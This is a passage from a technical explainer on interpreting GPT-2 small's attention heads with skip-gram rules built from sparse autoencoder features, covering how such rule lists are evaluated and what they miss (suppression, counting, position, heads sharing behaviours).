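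Feature 1476 of the same head is active in texts about cars and needs many more rules. One of its passages describes a "matching vehicle veering off the highway and stopping", another is about a new sports sedan, and a third is about Tesla owners and Autopilot. These are the scores that Friedman and colleagues give for the top pairs:

| Key | Value score | Queries (attention score) | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
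| vehicle | 0.145 | sober (0.141), cruise (0.128), accelerate (0.126) | 0.0204, 0.0186, 0.0183 |
| vehicles | 0.139 | sober (0.122), cruise (0.110), instrument (0.109) | 0.0170, 0.0153, 0.0152 |
| truck | 0.096 | sober (0.118), seat (0.097), Bra (0.097) | 0.0113, 0.0093, 0.0093 |

Here the sixth-highest product is 74% of the highest, compared with 43% for the "If … then" feature. None of the nine pairs, read literally as tokens, matches any of the three passages. The first passage contains "vehicle", but it ends in "stopping", which isn't among the queries shown. The second and third contain none of the three keys. The description has to include keys much further down the ranking, such as "sedan" and "Tesla", to cover them.

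Friedman and colleagues consider the longer list still relatively simple to understand, because its rules don't interact. One can read each pair separately and summarise them all as "a word for a vehicle earlier, and a word related to driving now". The reader has to supply this summary, because the method lists "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" as separate keys. The reader decides that they form a category and which other words belong to it. This requires some of the judgement that the method was supposed to replace, but the reader can now check the summary against explicit pairs with scores.

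### From features back to tokens

In the first layer, translating keys and queries into tokens is fairly easy. With about 50,000 tokens and up to 128 positions, the input SAE can receive only about 6.4 million different vectors, and *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* describes how to generate all of them. One can therefore check a feature's activation on every possible input, rather than only on a set of exemplars. Friedman and colleagues label each feature with the tokens that activate it most.

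The labels are still approximate. The SAE has about half as many features as GPT-2 has tokens, so it can't give every token its own feature. A key labeled "If" stands for "If" and any other tokens that activate the same feature, and a rule can match on any of them.

The output side of a rule can't be translated this way, because in GPT-2 the unembedding matrix no longer gives a first-layer head's full effect on the next token. The method therefore finds rules of the form "If … then → feature 94". Friedman and colleagues explain the idea with rules like "Vancouver … speaks → English", but these are schematic, because the extraction never establishes that a feature means "English".

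One partial solution is to calculate which logits an output feature raises directly, ignoring all later layers. Kissane and colleagues used this calculation, among other material, to interpret features. The top token was a question mark for a feature active inside questions, and "17" for one active after "aged 16 to". The calculation is less useful if later layers do most of the processing, as they may for many first-layer features. Friedman and colleagues instead suggest using exemplars for the output side, or refining a description step by step using the keys and queries already found.

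The inputs to later layers also need to be translated. In a model without MLPs, one could replace a second-layer head's key and query features with the first-layer rules that activate them, which would produce longer patterns such as "[a] … [b] … [c] → d". If the key and the query each have 100 first-layer rules, a single second-layer rule stands for up to 10,000 of these patterns.

In GPT-2, this replacement is incomplete because MLPs contribute to the features too. An MLP can create a feature from a combination of inputs, and no skip-gram rule describes that step. For example, rules that trace features back only through attention heads would miss the first MLP's role in GPT-2's attention sink. A tool by Kissane and colleagues, which traces an attention feature back through earlier attention layers, has the same limitation. It holds the attention weights fixed and skips the MLPs because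 their effect isn't linear.

Friedman and colleagues still extract rules for all twelve layers, using the features of the residual stream at each layer as keys and queries. The scores are defined the same way in every layer. But a key in the ninth layer no longer corresponds to a small set of tokens, and interpreting it usually requires reading exemplars again.

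## How well the rules predict, and what the scores measure

A list of skip-gram rules gives a definite prediction at every position in a text, even if nobody has labelled the features in it, so Friedman and colleagues could test their lists by comparing the predictions with the features' actual activations. The lists did fairly well on a sample in which the feature was active half the time. In ordinary text, most features are inactive almost everywhere, so lists with similar scores could produce far more false positives than true positives.

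### The test

For each head in GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues picked 100 output features at random and recorded their activations on 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens. They considered only features active in at least 100 of these sequences (150 according to the paper's appendix). They collected two kinds of examples for each feature.

1. The positive examples are the sequences with the highest activations, cut off at the position where the activation peaks.
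2. The negative examples are random sequences in which the feature is inactive, cut off at a random position from the second to the last.

A list predicts that the feature is active if any of its rules matches at the final position. A pair counts as a rule only if its attention score and value score are both positive.

According to the paper's main text, each feature has 100 positive and 100 negative examples, split equally between choosing rules and testing them. The appendix gives 150 of each, split into three equal parts. Either way, each feature's score depends on about 50 positive and 50 negative examples.

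Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the list predicts. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If a list matches 45 of the 50 positives and 5 of the 50 negatives, all three are 0.9. A list that always predicts "active" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. On this data, a list needs a higher F1 than that to be useful.

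### The results

Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, though their abstract doesn't define "well". Longer lists of rules did better than shorter ones. The gradient-based ranking had higher recall than the weight-based one when there were few rules, but its precision was lower. Features in later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules, which Friedman and colleagues think could be due to limitations of the input features.

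One hundred rules are very few compared with the 604 million possible pairs. The weight-based lists are also made without any text, so memorised training examples can't explain their scores. The scores are good evidence that the weights contain readable information about when a feature is active.

The precision figures need more care, because average precision can fall as the rule lists get longer even when no prediction becomes less reliable. If a list predicts no activations, its precision is zero divided by zero, which Friedman and colleagues set to 1. Suppose that very short lists never match anything for 60 of 100 features and have a precision of 0.7 for the other 40. Their average precision is then 0.88. If longer lists match something for all 100 features, again with a precision of 0.7, the average drops to 0.7.

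Weight-based lists can include pairs that rarely occur in text, so they are probably more likely to predict nothing and get a precision of 1. This may account for some of the difference between the two rankings. F1 doesn't have this problem, because a list that predicts nothing has a recall of zero.

### Near-misses

A bigger weakness is that random negative examples rarely look like positive ones. Suppose a feature responds to "If … then", and one token in 1,000 is "then". The chance that at least one of 50 random negatives ends in "then" is only about 5%. A description that ignores "If" and predicts an activation at every "then" would therefore usually score as well as the correct rule. For features like this, the test hardly checks the key, the earlier token that makes the rule a skip-gram.

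Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours recall over precision for this reason. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) studied the problem more generally in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, where they tested 18 ways of scoring explanations. They made correct explanations too narrow or too broad and checked whether the score fell. To make an explanation too broad, they randomly added inputs until it covered about twice as many.

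F1 and correlation both passed the two tests on uniformly sampled inputs. Correlation failed the second test when half the inputs came from the strongest activations and half were random, which is close to how Friedman and colleagues sampled. Oikarinen and colleagues didn't report how F1 does on such samples, but one can calculate it.

Suppose a feature is active at 1% of positions, and a description covers all of these plus an equal number of others. On uniformly sampled text, half the positions it covers are wrong, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. A balanced sample has as many inactive positions as active ones, and the description covers only one in 99 of the inactive ones, so its expected precision is about 0.99 and its F1 about 0.995. If the sample has 50 inactive positions, there's a 60% chance that the description covers none of them and gets a perfect score.

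The positive examples are also selected, since they are the 150 sequences where the feature is most active. For a feature active in 10,000 of the 50,000 sequences, these are the top 1.5%, but for one active in only 150, they include its weakest activations. Recall therefore measures something different for common and rare features, and for common ones it is a poor measure of how well the rules predict typical activations.

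### From a balanced sample to ordinary text

Precision also depends on how common the positives are. If π is the share of positions where the feature is active, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate (the share of inactive positions where the list wrongly predicts an activation), then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table illustrates this with an invented list that has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The table's numbers are not results from GPT-2.

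| Share of positions where the feature is active | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced sample) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A feature that is active 1% of the time is active at 100 of 10,000 positions in ordinary text. The rules correctly predict 90 of these, but they also predict activity at 990 positions where the feature is inactive. The same rules produce so many false alarms here because there are 99 inactive positions for every active one.

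Such low rates are realistic, because SAE training pushes most activations to zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data designed to be realistic, gives its features base activation rates from 0.05% to 40%.

To reach a precision of 0.9 at an activation rate of 1%, a list needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Fifty negatives are too few to establish this for a single feature. Even if the list makes no mistakes on them, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false-positive rate is 5.8%. At that rate, and with a recall of 0.9, its precision in ordinary text would be only 14%. The average over thousands of features is much more certain, but it doesn't show which lists are reliable.

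The lists of Friedman and colleagues may still do well in ordinary text. Their false-positive rates could be far below 10%, especially if the queries are rare tokens. One could check by applying the lists to every position in a large random sample of text and counting the matches.

### Longer contexts

A rule matches no matter how far back the key occurred, so false alarms also become more likely as the text gets longer. If a key is active at one position in 1,000, and positions are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 6% for 64 tokens and 64% for 1,024, the longest context GPT-2 small can process.

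At the end of a 1,024-token context, "If … then" would match 64% of all occurrences of "then" even if the two words were unrelated, so it would be little better than a rule for "then" alone. The rule wouldn't match at 64% of all positions, because the query also has to be active. Words tend to cluster in real text, so more contexts lack the key than this calculation suggests.

Adding keys to the list has the same effect. If a description has 20 keys that each occur at one position in 1,000, about 72% of 64-token contexts contain at least one of them by chance. Features with many rules, such as the one for texts about cars, are therefore more prone to false alarms than the one for "If … then".

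The actual head, by contrast, attends less to a given key as the context gets longer. Suppose the key has an attention score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. The key receives 70% of the attention in a context of 64 tokens, but only 13% in one of 1,024. The rule matches in both cases, while the feature's activation may fall to zero in the longer text. Friedman and colleagues' test can't show this, because its positive examples have at most 64 tokens and its negative examples average about 33.

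### Scoring the strength of activations

F1 treats an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 10. Suppose a feature's activations at four positions are 10, 1, 0 and 0, and a list predicts "active" at the first two. The list's F1 is 1, but the correlation between its predictions (1, 1, 0, 0) and the activations is only 0.65, because it predicts the same value for the strong activation and the weak one.

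*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made correlation the standard score for explanations in words. In this OpenAI study, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that Huang and colleagues later tested. To score a description, the researchers gave it to GPT-4 with a passage and had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

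Few explanations scored well. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues report about 1,700. Even these scores are hard to interpret because, as Feldhus and Kopf point out, a high score may reflect a good explanation or just the skill of the model that simulates the neuron.

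A short program can check whether a rule matches, so rule lists don't need a simulator. Friedman and colleagues' method produces a number for each prediction, which they reduce to "active" or "inactive" for simplicity, acknowledging that this discards potentially meaningful information. Correlation would reveal lists that find the right positions but get the strengths wrong.

Combining top passages with random ones would not solve the sampling problem. Bills and colleagues did this, which is why their scores didn't reflect so many of the errors that Huang and colleagues found. In Huang and colleagues' sample of 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8, the correlation between a neuron's score and its F1 was −0.1. Such a narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation, but a high score didn't guarantee a high F1.

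### Testing every position in a passage

Friedman and colleagues modelled their evaluation on earlier work about neurons. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automatically extracted token patterns for all the MLP neurons in a six-layer transformer. They got these patterns by running the model on text, whereas skip-gram rules come from the model's weights.

The method starts with ten passages that strongly activate a neuron. It shortens each passage to the fewest preceding tokens that preserve at least half the activation, then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to find which ones matter. A second language model suggests substitutes for the important tokens, and the method keeps those that still activate the neuron. The result is a set of patterns such as "'everyone' if 'except' occurred before it", in which some positions can hold any token.

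Foote and colleagues tested these patterns on ten further passages of 1,024 tokens each. They counted a neuron as firing if its activation exceeded half the maximum they had observed. They also tested two lookup tables made from the same ten training passages. One predicts firing from the current token alone, and the other also requires the preceding tokens to match exactly. The results in the table are averages over all neurons in a layer.

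| Description | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | Precision, sixth layer | Recall, sixth layer | F1, sixth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted patterns | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Current token only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Exact preceding tokens | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

This test includes near-misses, because most positions in a passage that activates the neuron don't activate it, and many of them share the topic and vocabulary of the positions that do. This makes false alarms easier to detect than with random negatives. Precision on this test still differs from precision on ordinary text, because every test passage comes from the neuron's strongest activations.

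In the first layer, the current token alone reaches an F1 of 0.53, and context adds 0.15. Most of the patterns' success therefore comes from the current token, which would be easy to miss without this baseline. A similar baseline for skip-gram rules would delete the keys from every list and score the queries alone. If F1 barely changed, the original test would have provided no evidence for the keys.

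The scores also fell in later layers, as they did for skip-gram rules. Foote and colleagues attribute this to neurons in those layers responding to more abstract concepts in more varied contexts. They used a different method and studied a different kind of component, so limitations of SAE features can't fully explain why scores fell in both papers. The F1 values aren't comparable between the two papers.

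### Looking for counterexamples

Huang and colleagues used a stricter test than either of these. They had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and put them into sentences, rather than relying on a random sample to include near-misses. If the neuron stayed inactive, the explanation was too broad. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it.

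The explanations had an average F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they were paired with random neurons. A similar baseline for rule lists would be to score each output feature with the list of another feature from the same head. Because output features in a head can share queries, this would show how specific a list is.

Counterexamples should be easier to generate for rules than for explanations in English. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, and more than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contained the phrase "related to". The rule "If … then" is much clearer, at least in the first layer, where one can check which tokens activate each feature. One could write sentences with "If" at different distances from "then" and with different words between them, and count how often the feature is active. This would reveal false alarms,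 which almost never appear among 50 random negatives. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language may be better for explanations than English.

They also asked whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as the explanations imply. For a neuron explained as representing years, one can run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron does represent the year, the model should now answer "2001".

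Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on groups of neurons with similar explanations. On every task except numbers, the groups they selected using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random groups. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so the swaps could work with the right neurons. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

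The F1 scores of Friedman and colleagues measure how well a list of rules predicts when a feature is active. A list could predict this perfectly even if later layers don't use the feature, so the scores don't show whether the feature matters to the model. An intervention test would also require a description of what the feature does to the model's output, which skip-gram rules for GPT-2 don't provide.

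### Evaluation practice since 2024

More recent methods fix some of the sampling problems. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI described tests in which a language model has to identify the passages that match an explanation. For each feature, the tests use five activating passages from every tenth of the activation range, so they include weak activations. EleutherAI found that explanations written from top activations alone did worse on this broader sample. Friedman and colleagues' gradient-based ranking could have the same problem, since it also selects rules using the strongest activations.

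EleutherAI also tried using similar features to find near-misses. In its example, a feature is active at "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "active at 'stop'" is too broad, but random passages would rarely expose the error. Passages that activate a closely related feature are more likely to contain "stop" in other contexts. For skip-gram rules, testing on these passages could show whether a list distinguishes its feature from others with the same query. EleutherAI considered its results preliminary because the method didn't fully account for features that are active together.

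Standard tools have since adopted sampling across the whole range of activations. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers an EleutherAI score in which a model judges whether highlighted tokens should activate a feature. The activating passages come from different parts of the range. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Top Activations* that evaluations by human raters are unreliable because they typically use only the strongest activations.

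There is still no standard score. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports the average F1 because accuracy is misleading for features that are inactive most of the time. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still use the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Oikarinen and colleagues compared several scores on neurons with a known function and found that correlation was the best at identifying the correct explanation. F1 was somewhat worse, which they attribute to its ignoring activation strength. However, correlation computed on a mixture of top and random inputs did worse than F1 computed on the full data, so the choice of examples can matter more than the choice of formula.

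*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data with known features, so one can calculate how precisely an SAE feature matches a true one. Friedman and colleagues could compare their rules only with features that an SAE had found in GPT-2. A rule list with a perfect F1 would describe such a feature correctly even if the feature were an artefact of the SAE.

Tests of causal effects remain less common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a score based on the effect of changing a feature inside the model, and found that it could explain some features that other scores missed. But Feldhus and Kopf concluded in their 2025 survey that most automated scores still measured correlations. They called for more interventions and for stress tests on adversarial or unfamiliar texts. An obvious stress test for skip-gram rules is to keep the key and query and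 change the other tokens, since they compete for the same attention.

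## Suppression, counting and position: what a list of skip-grams leaves out

Friedman and colleagues took texts that matched a skip-gram rule in GPT-2 small and added words that compete with the key for attention. The output features became weaker on average, although the rules still matched. A list of skip-grams also leaves out how often the key occurs, how far back it is, and which other features are active at the same positions.

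### Absence rules

To find absence rules, in which an input feature suppresses the output feature, Friedman and colleagues start from one skip-gram rule for the output feature, with key k and query q. They then search for a distractor, an input feature k′ that meets two conditions:

1. Its attention score with the query is higher than the key's: A(q, k′) > A(q, k).
2. Its value score is negative: V(k′) < 0.

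Their example is feature 429 of the first head in the first layer, which is active at the end of web addresses. It is active at the last "com" in "http://video.cnbc.com" but not in "http://twitter.com". The query is "com", and these are the published scores:

| Input feature | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

"twitter" meets both conditions, but its value score is so small that, with equal activations and full attention, it would lower the output feature by only a seventeenth as much as "://" raises it. It reduces the feature mostly by drawing attention away from "://".

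Suppose all three input features have an activation of 7.5. The attention score for "twitter" then exceeds the score for "://" by 7.5² × 0.018, or about 1.01, so "twitter" gets 2.75 times as much attention. The table uses invented softmax terms with this ratio, 20 for "://" and 55 for each "twitter". All other tokens, which have no effect on the output feature, share a term of 10.

| Copies of "twitter" | Weight on "://" | Weight on "twitter" | Added by "://" | Added by "twitter" | Total |
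|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

About 92% of the drop from 0.60 to 0.18 would occur even if "twitter" had a value score of zero, because "twitter" competes with other tokens for attention. Shlegeris proposed this mechanism for Python keywords in 2023, and it is also why skip-trigrams fail in his exclusive-or task.

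A distractor therefore doesn't need a negative value score. If a new source takes a share a of the attention, the total changes from v̄ to (1 − a)v̄ + av′, where v̄ is the previous total and v′ is the new source's effect at full attention. The total falls whenever v′ is less than v̄. In the example, a token with an effect of 0.3 would also weaken the feature, although it looks like a weak key.

The URL feature has become a feature for "URLs, except those containing 'twitter'". Friedman and colleagues compare this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a general concept among several narrower features.

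### How common distractors are

The October 2025 version of the paper gives two figures for the first layer: over a fourth of features have an absence rule (abstract), and over a third of skip-gram features have at least one distractor (introduction). The paper doesn't explain the difference. Distractors become more common in later layers, and most skip-gram features across the whole model have at least one.

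The main text and the appendix also choose the starting rule differently. In the main text, k is the key with the highest value score, and q is the query with the highest attention score for that key. In the appendix, k and q are the pair with the highest product of the two scores. The appendix pair's value score can't exceed the main-text pair's, so its attention score must be at least as high. A rival usually needs a higher score to beat the appendix pair, so the appendix's version of the test should find fewer distractors.

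Both versions can overcount, because they search thousands of features and need only one to meet the conditions. The query q is the one that attends most to k, but it may attend more to other keys. Suppose three features have higher attention scores with q than k does, and each one's value score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that at least one of them counts as a distractor is then 87.5%. Such a feature may never occur in the same text as k and q. The starting rule may never match any text either, since the test selects it by its weights.

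*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies the softmax to a query feature's scores with all the features in the dictionary, rather than comparing one key with one rival. This gives the share of attention each feature would receive if all of them were present. Features that receive a large average share from the queries that attend to them most count as "key hubs". A hub could act as a distractor for many rules in the same head. But no real text contains every feature, so these shares can't show how often this competition occurs.

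The test can also undercount. It misses rivals with small positive value scores, and groups of rivals that each have a lower attention score than the key but together take most of its attention. It checks only one pair per output feature, even though some features need a hundred rules. It also does not cover suppression that starts at the destination, which can happen without an additional distractor in the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 model that increase a later head's attention to the first token. In the median head of that model, the first token's output is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so these neurons mostly reduce the head's output.

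### What distractors do in real and edited texts

Friedman and colleagues checked how often distractors matter in text. Depending on the layer, between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a rule's key and query also contained the distractor. The output feature's average activation was lower in these examples than in those without the distractor. This comparison can't isolate the distractor's effect, because texts that mention Twitter, for example, differ from other texts in many other ways.

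For features in the first layer, they therefore found the token that most strongly activates the distractor feature and added one to four copies of it to the beginning of texts that contained the key and the query. The average activation fell further with each additional copy.

This is the best evidence that distractors cause the suppression, but the paper reports no comparison with a neutral word. Adding any token takes some attention from the key and moves every other token to a later position. In the invented URL example, a neutral token with a softmax term of 1 would reduce the weight on "://" only from 0.67 to 0.65. Adding neutral words instead of distractors would show how much of the measured drop is specific to distractors.

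The averages that Friedman and colleagues plot all lie between roughly 0.3 and 0.5, so even several distractors weakened the typical feature without switching it off. A rule such as "active after '://' and 'com', unless 'twitter' occurred" would therefore be too strict for many features, while the plain skip-gram rule is too lenient.

Exceptions could also make a description much longer. A head with 2,048 output features and 100 rules for each has 204,800 rules, and ten exceptions per rule would add about two million entries. One could instead attach the exceptions to queries, because attention scores are the same for all of a head's output features and the distractor's value score often matters little. With 24,576 possible queries, ten exceptions each would add at most 245,760 entries for the whole head.

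### Counting

The number of times a distractor appears can determine whether it outweighs the pattern it competes with. In the URL example, each "://" adds 20 × 0.119 = 2.38 to the weighted sum before softmax normalization, and each "twitter" subtracts 55 × 0.007 = 0.385, so one "://" is outweighed only when "twitter" appears at least seven times. Friedman and colleagues call this a counting rule, meaning that the output depends on whether one pattern occurs often enough compared with another.

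A head can also count copies of a single token if it has an attention sink. Let w be the softmax term of each copy and s the term of the sink, and suppose that other tokens get negligible attention. The total weight on n copies is then

n·w / (n·w + s)

With w = 1 and s = 4, this gives the following weights:

| Copies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight on the copies | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

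The attention weight rises with every copy but soon levels off. Going from one copy to two adds 0.13, while going from eight to nine adds only about 0.03. The output feature can also have a threshold. If full attention would add 1 to the feature's input and the SAE encoder subtracts 0.4 before the ReLU, the feature becomes active at the third copy.

Without a sink, s is zero and the total weight is always 1, so the count disappears from the sum. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) uses a beginning-of-sequence token as the sink. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) gives a construction that works without one. The current token attends only to copies of itself, including its own position, so each of c copies gets a weight of about 1/c. If the value vector at the current position contains a marker, the head outputs 1/c times that marker. A later layer would then have to convert 1/c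 back into c.

In GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer that seems to count the word "games". These are the four passages they show, all of which end in "games":

| Passage | Occurrences of "games" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Girls and video games | 4 | 0.79 |
| Bugs in old games | 3 | 0.63 |
| Games for Wear OS | 2 | 0.58 |
| A team's record in close games | 2 | 0.51 |

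The order fits counting, but it also fits a slightly different explanation, in which the feature measures the share of attention that "games" receives. Of the two passages with two occurrences, the shorter one, on Wear OS, has the higher activation. But these are only four passages, all among those that activate the feature most. Deleting one "games" at a time from the same text would be a better test. The paper reports no estimate of how many features count.

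### Sums over the whole context

The "games" feature belongs to head 10. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, lists this head among six in GPT-2 small's first layer that spread their attention over a long stretch of text. He approximates their combined output as a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens and uses it to find neurons in the first MLP that respond to what kind of text the input is. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "UK", "favour" and "Labour" push its input one way, and "color", "mom" and "Texas" push it the other.

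A list of skip-grams describes such a neuron badly because it predicts an activation as soon as one rule matches, even if the match is a single "London" in a text full of American spellings. The obvious fix is a weighted vote, in which each token adds or subtracts its own amount. A complete vote needs a number for each of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, but the fifty largest positive and fifty largest negative numbers may be enough for a reader to recognise the pattern.

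Votes with opposite signs can also track bracket nesting. If a head attends equally to all tokens, and opening brackets add 1 while closing brackets subtract 1, the output is the current nesting depth divided by the length of the text. For "(()(" it is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Friedman and colleagues refer to a construction of this kind in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021), which proves that a two-layer transformer can generate correctly nested brackets of several types up to a fixed depth. The distractor test would miss the closing bracket because its attention score is no higher than the opening bracket's, even though its value score is negative.

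A trained model can learn something similar. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to follow. They studied how one model predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket detector" over the context, and a second head compares the result with an attention sink, which acts as a threshold.

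Because the first head averages, its output shrinks as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Models of similar ability without the restriction on their weights made the same mistake. These results show that one can test an account of counting on new inputs, but they don't show that GPT-2 counts brackets this way.

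Heads can also measure the distance from a sink. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes first-layer heads that help a model track the number of characters in the current line. In a simplified version, the previous line break gets all the attention at first, and each later token takes a fixed share α. With α = 0.05, the weight on the line break falls to 0.6 after eight tokens. The real heads start at different points. One attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. A skip-gram rule with the line break as its key would match at every position in the line, so it would contain no information about the line's length.

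Adding "at least three times" to a rule lengthens it by only one number, but the right number changes with the context. If each "games" has a softmax term of 3 and every other token has a term of 1, three copies get 35% of the attention in a 20-token text and 14% in a 60-token text. A rule based on the share of attention would be more accurate than one based on the count, but applying it requires adding up the softmax terms of all the tokens.

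### Distance and other interacting pairs

A pair of features with a high attention score may not lead to attention, because other pairs at the same two positions can have negative scores. With 20 active features at each position, the total score is a sum of 400 terms.

In their example, the words "If" and "then" might have a positive attention score, while the features for the words' positions have a negative one when "If" is much earlier. If the words add 3.3 to the score and the positions subtract 3, the softmax term for "If" is only about a twentieth of what the words alone would give it. The skip-gram "If … then" leaves out this effect because it matches at any distance.

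In the first layer, this has a fairly cheap repair. Gibson approximates the attention weight as a product of two factors:

aᵢⱼ = pos(i, j) · content(i, j) / Σₘ pos(i, m) · content(i, m)

The content factor depends on the two tokens. The position factor, called the positional kernel, is the attention pattern the head would have if all source tokens were identical. For the six broad heads, approximating attention with these two factors typically moves about 5% of it to the wrong positions.

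Gibson found three types of kernel in the first layer. Local heads attend to nearby positions, slowly decaying heads attend broadly but favor recent text, and uniform heads attend about equally to all positions. The kernels depend mostly on the distance between source and destination and only weakly on the current token, so one curve per head can cover all of its rules. For example, if a kernel halved every 50 tokens, an "If" 200 tokens back would get about 1/14 the weight of one 10 tokens back. A local head's curve would show that "earlier" in its rules means "within the last few tokens".

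Competition should also matter least in the broad heads. Gibson shows that the sum in the denominator stays fairly stable across texts of the same kind, because it averages over many tokens. If it were exactly constant, each source would have a fixed effect for a given query and distance, and the head would add up skip-trigrams without interference. This partly supports Olah's view that competition is a second-order effect.

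It holds least well for heads 0, 6 and 8, whose denominators vary the most because these heads emphasise common words such as "the" to varying degrees. Programming texts are outliers for heads 6 and 8, and head 0 is the source of the "If … then", vehicle and URL features. Gibson measured the denominators about halfway through a 1,024-token context, while Friedman and colleagues used at most 64 tokens. If tokens were independent and attention uniform, the relative variation would be about 2.8 times larger at 64 tokens than at 512, so single distractors probably have less effect in long texts than in Friedman and colleagues' experiment.

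In later layers, a curve for distance isn't enough, because any of the features at the two positions can interact. Rules could require two pairs at once, but 10,000 candidate pairs allow about 50 million combinations. Alternatively, one could keep the existing pairs, add up the attention scores of all those that match, and apply the softmax. The list would stay the same length, but a reader could no longer check one rule at a time.

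### Looking for one feature and copying another

The search for skip-gram rules also works less well when one feature attracts attention and another activates the output feature, as in the hypothetical "previous token is an adjective" example.

Gao and colleagues found a clear case in a trained model of a head using one signal to choose where to attend and another to choose what to copy. The model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The first MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. A "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, so it finds the opening mark whichever kind it is, then copies the kind. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

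If these signals were features in an SAE, the search for skip-gram rules would fail. With invented scores, it would see the following:

| Input feature | Attention score | Value score for "close with a double mark" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Double-mark feature | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When a head needs one feature to determine where it attends and another to determine what it copies, neither feature looks important when one multiplies its attention score by its value score. This is less of a problem for rules about tokens in the first layer, because the token determines both. A single feature for the double quotation mark, for example, would have a high attention score and a high value score. The mismatch appears when different features describe different aspects of the same position, which is more common once MLPs have processed the tokens.

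A richer rule could have two parts, "attend to positions where feature a is active" and "copy feature b from there". If 100 features can attract attention and any of 100 others can supply the content, listing every combination takes 10,000 rules. Two lists need only 200 entries in total, so in this case the more accurate description is also shorter. These lists are essentially the QK and OV tables of 2021, restricted to the features that matter.

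The search would also have to change, because it begins by keeping only the 100 features with the highest value scores, which excludes the quote detector before the search uses any attention scores. The gradient-based ranking could otherwise have found the detector, since the gradient uses the value of everything at the source position, not just the key feature's own value score. If the search also kept the features with the highest attention scores, its candidates would include both the detector and the double-mark feature.

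## 2025: Whether a single head is the right unit to explain

Every skip-gram rule so far belongs to one attention head. Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each head, so their method can't find a feature that several heads produce together. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and at Fudan University in Shanghai looked for attention behaviours that span several heads and found many. They made less progress in explaining why a head attends where it does.

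### Skip-trigrams that share heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one attention behaviour spans several heads, while one head carries parts of several behaviours. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan looked for it in one-layer toy transformers. They trained the models on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The skip-trigrams were "OV-incoherent", meaning several destination tokens attend to the same source but need different next tokens, as in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head confuses such phrases, which is the bug described in 2021. When these skip-trigrams outnumbered the heads, the models divided each one between at least two heads.

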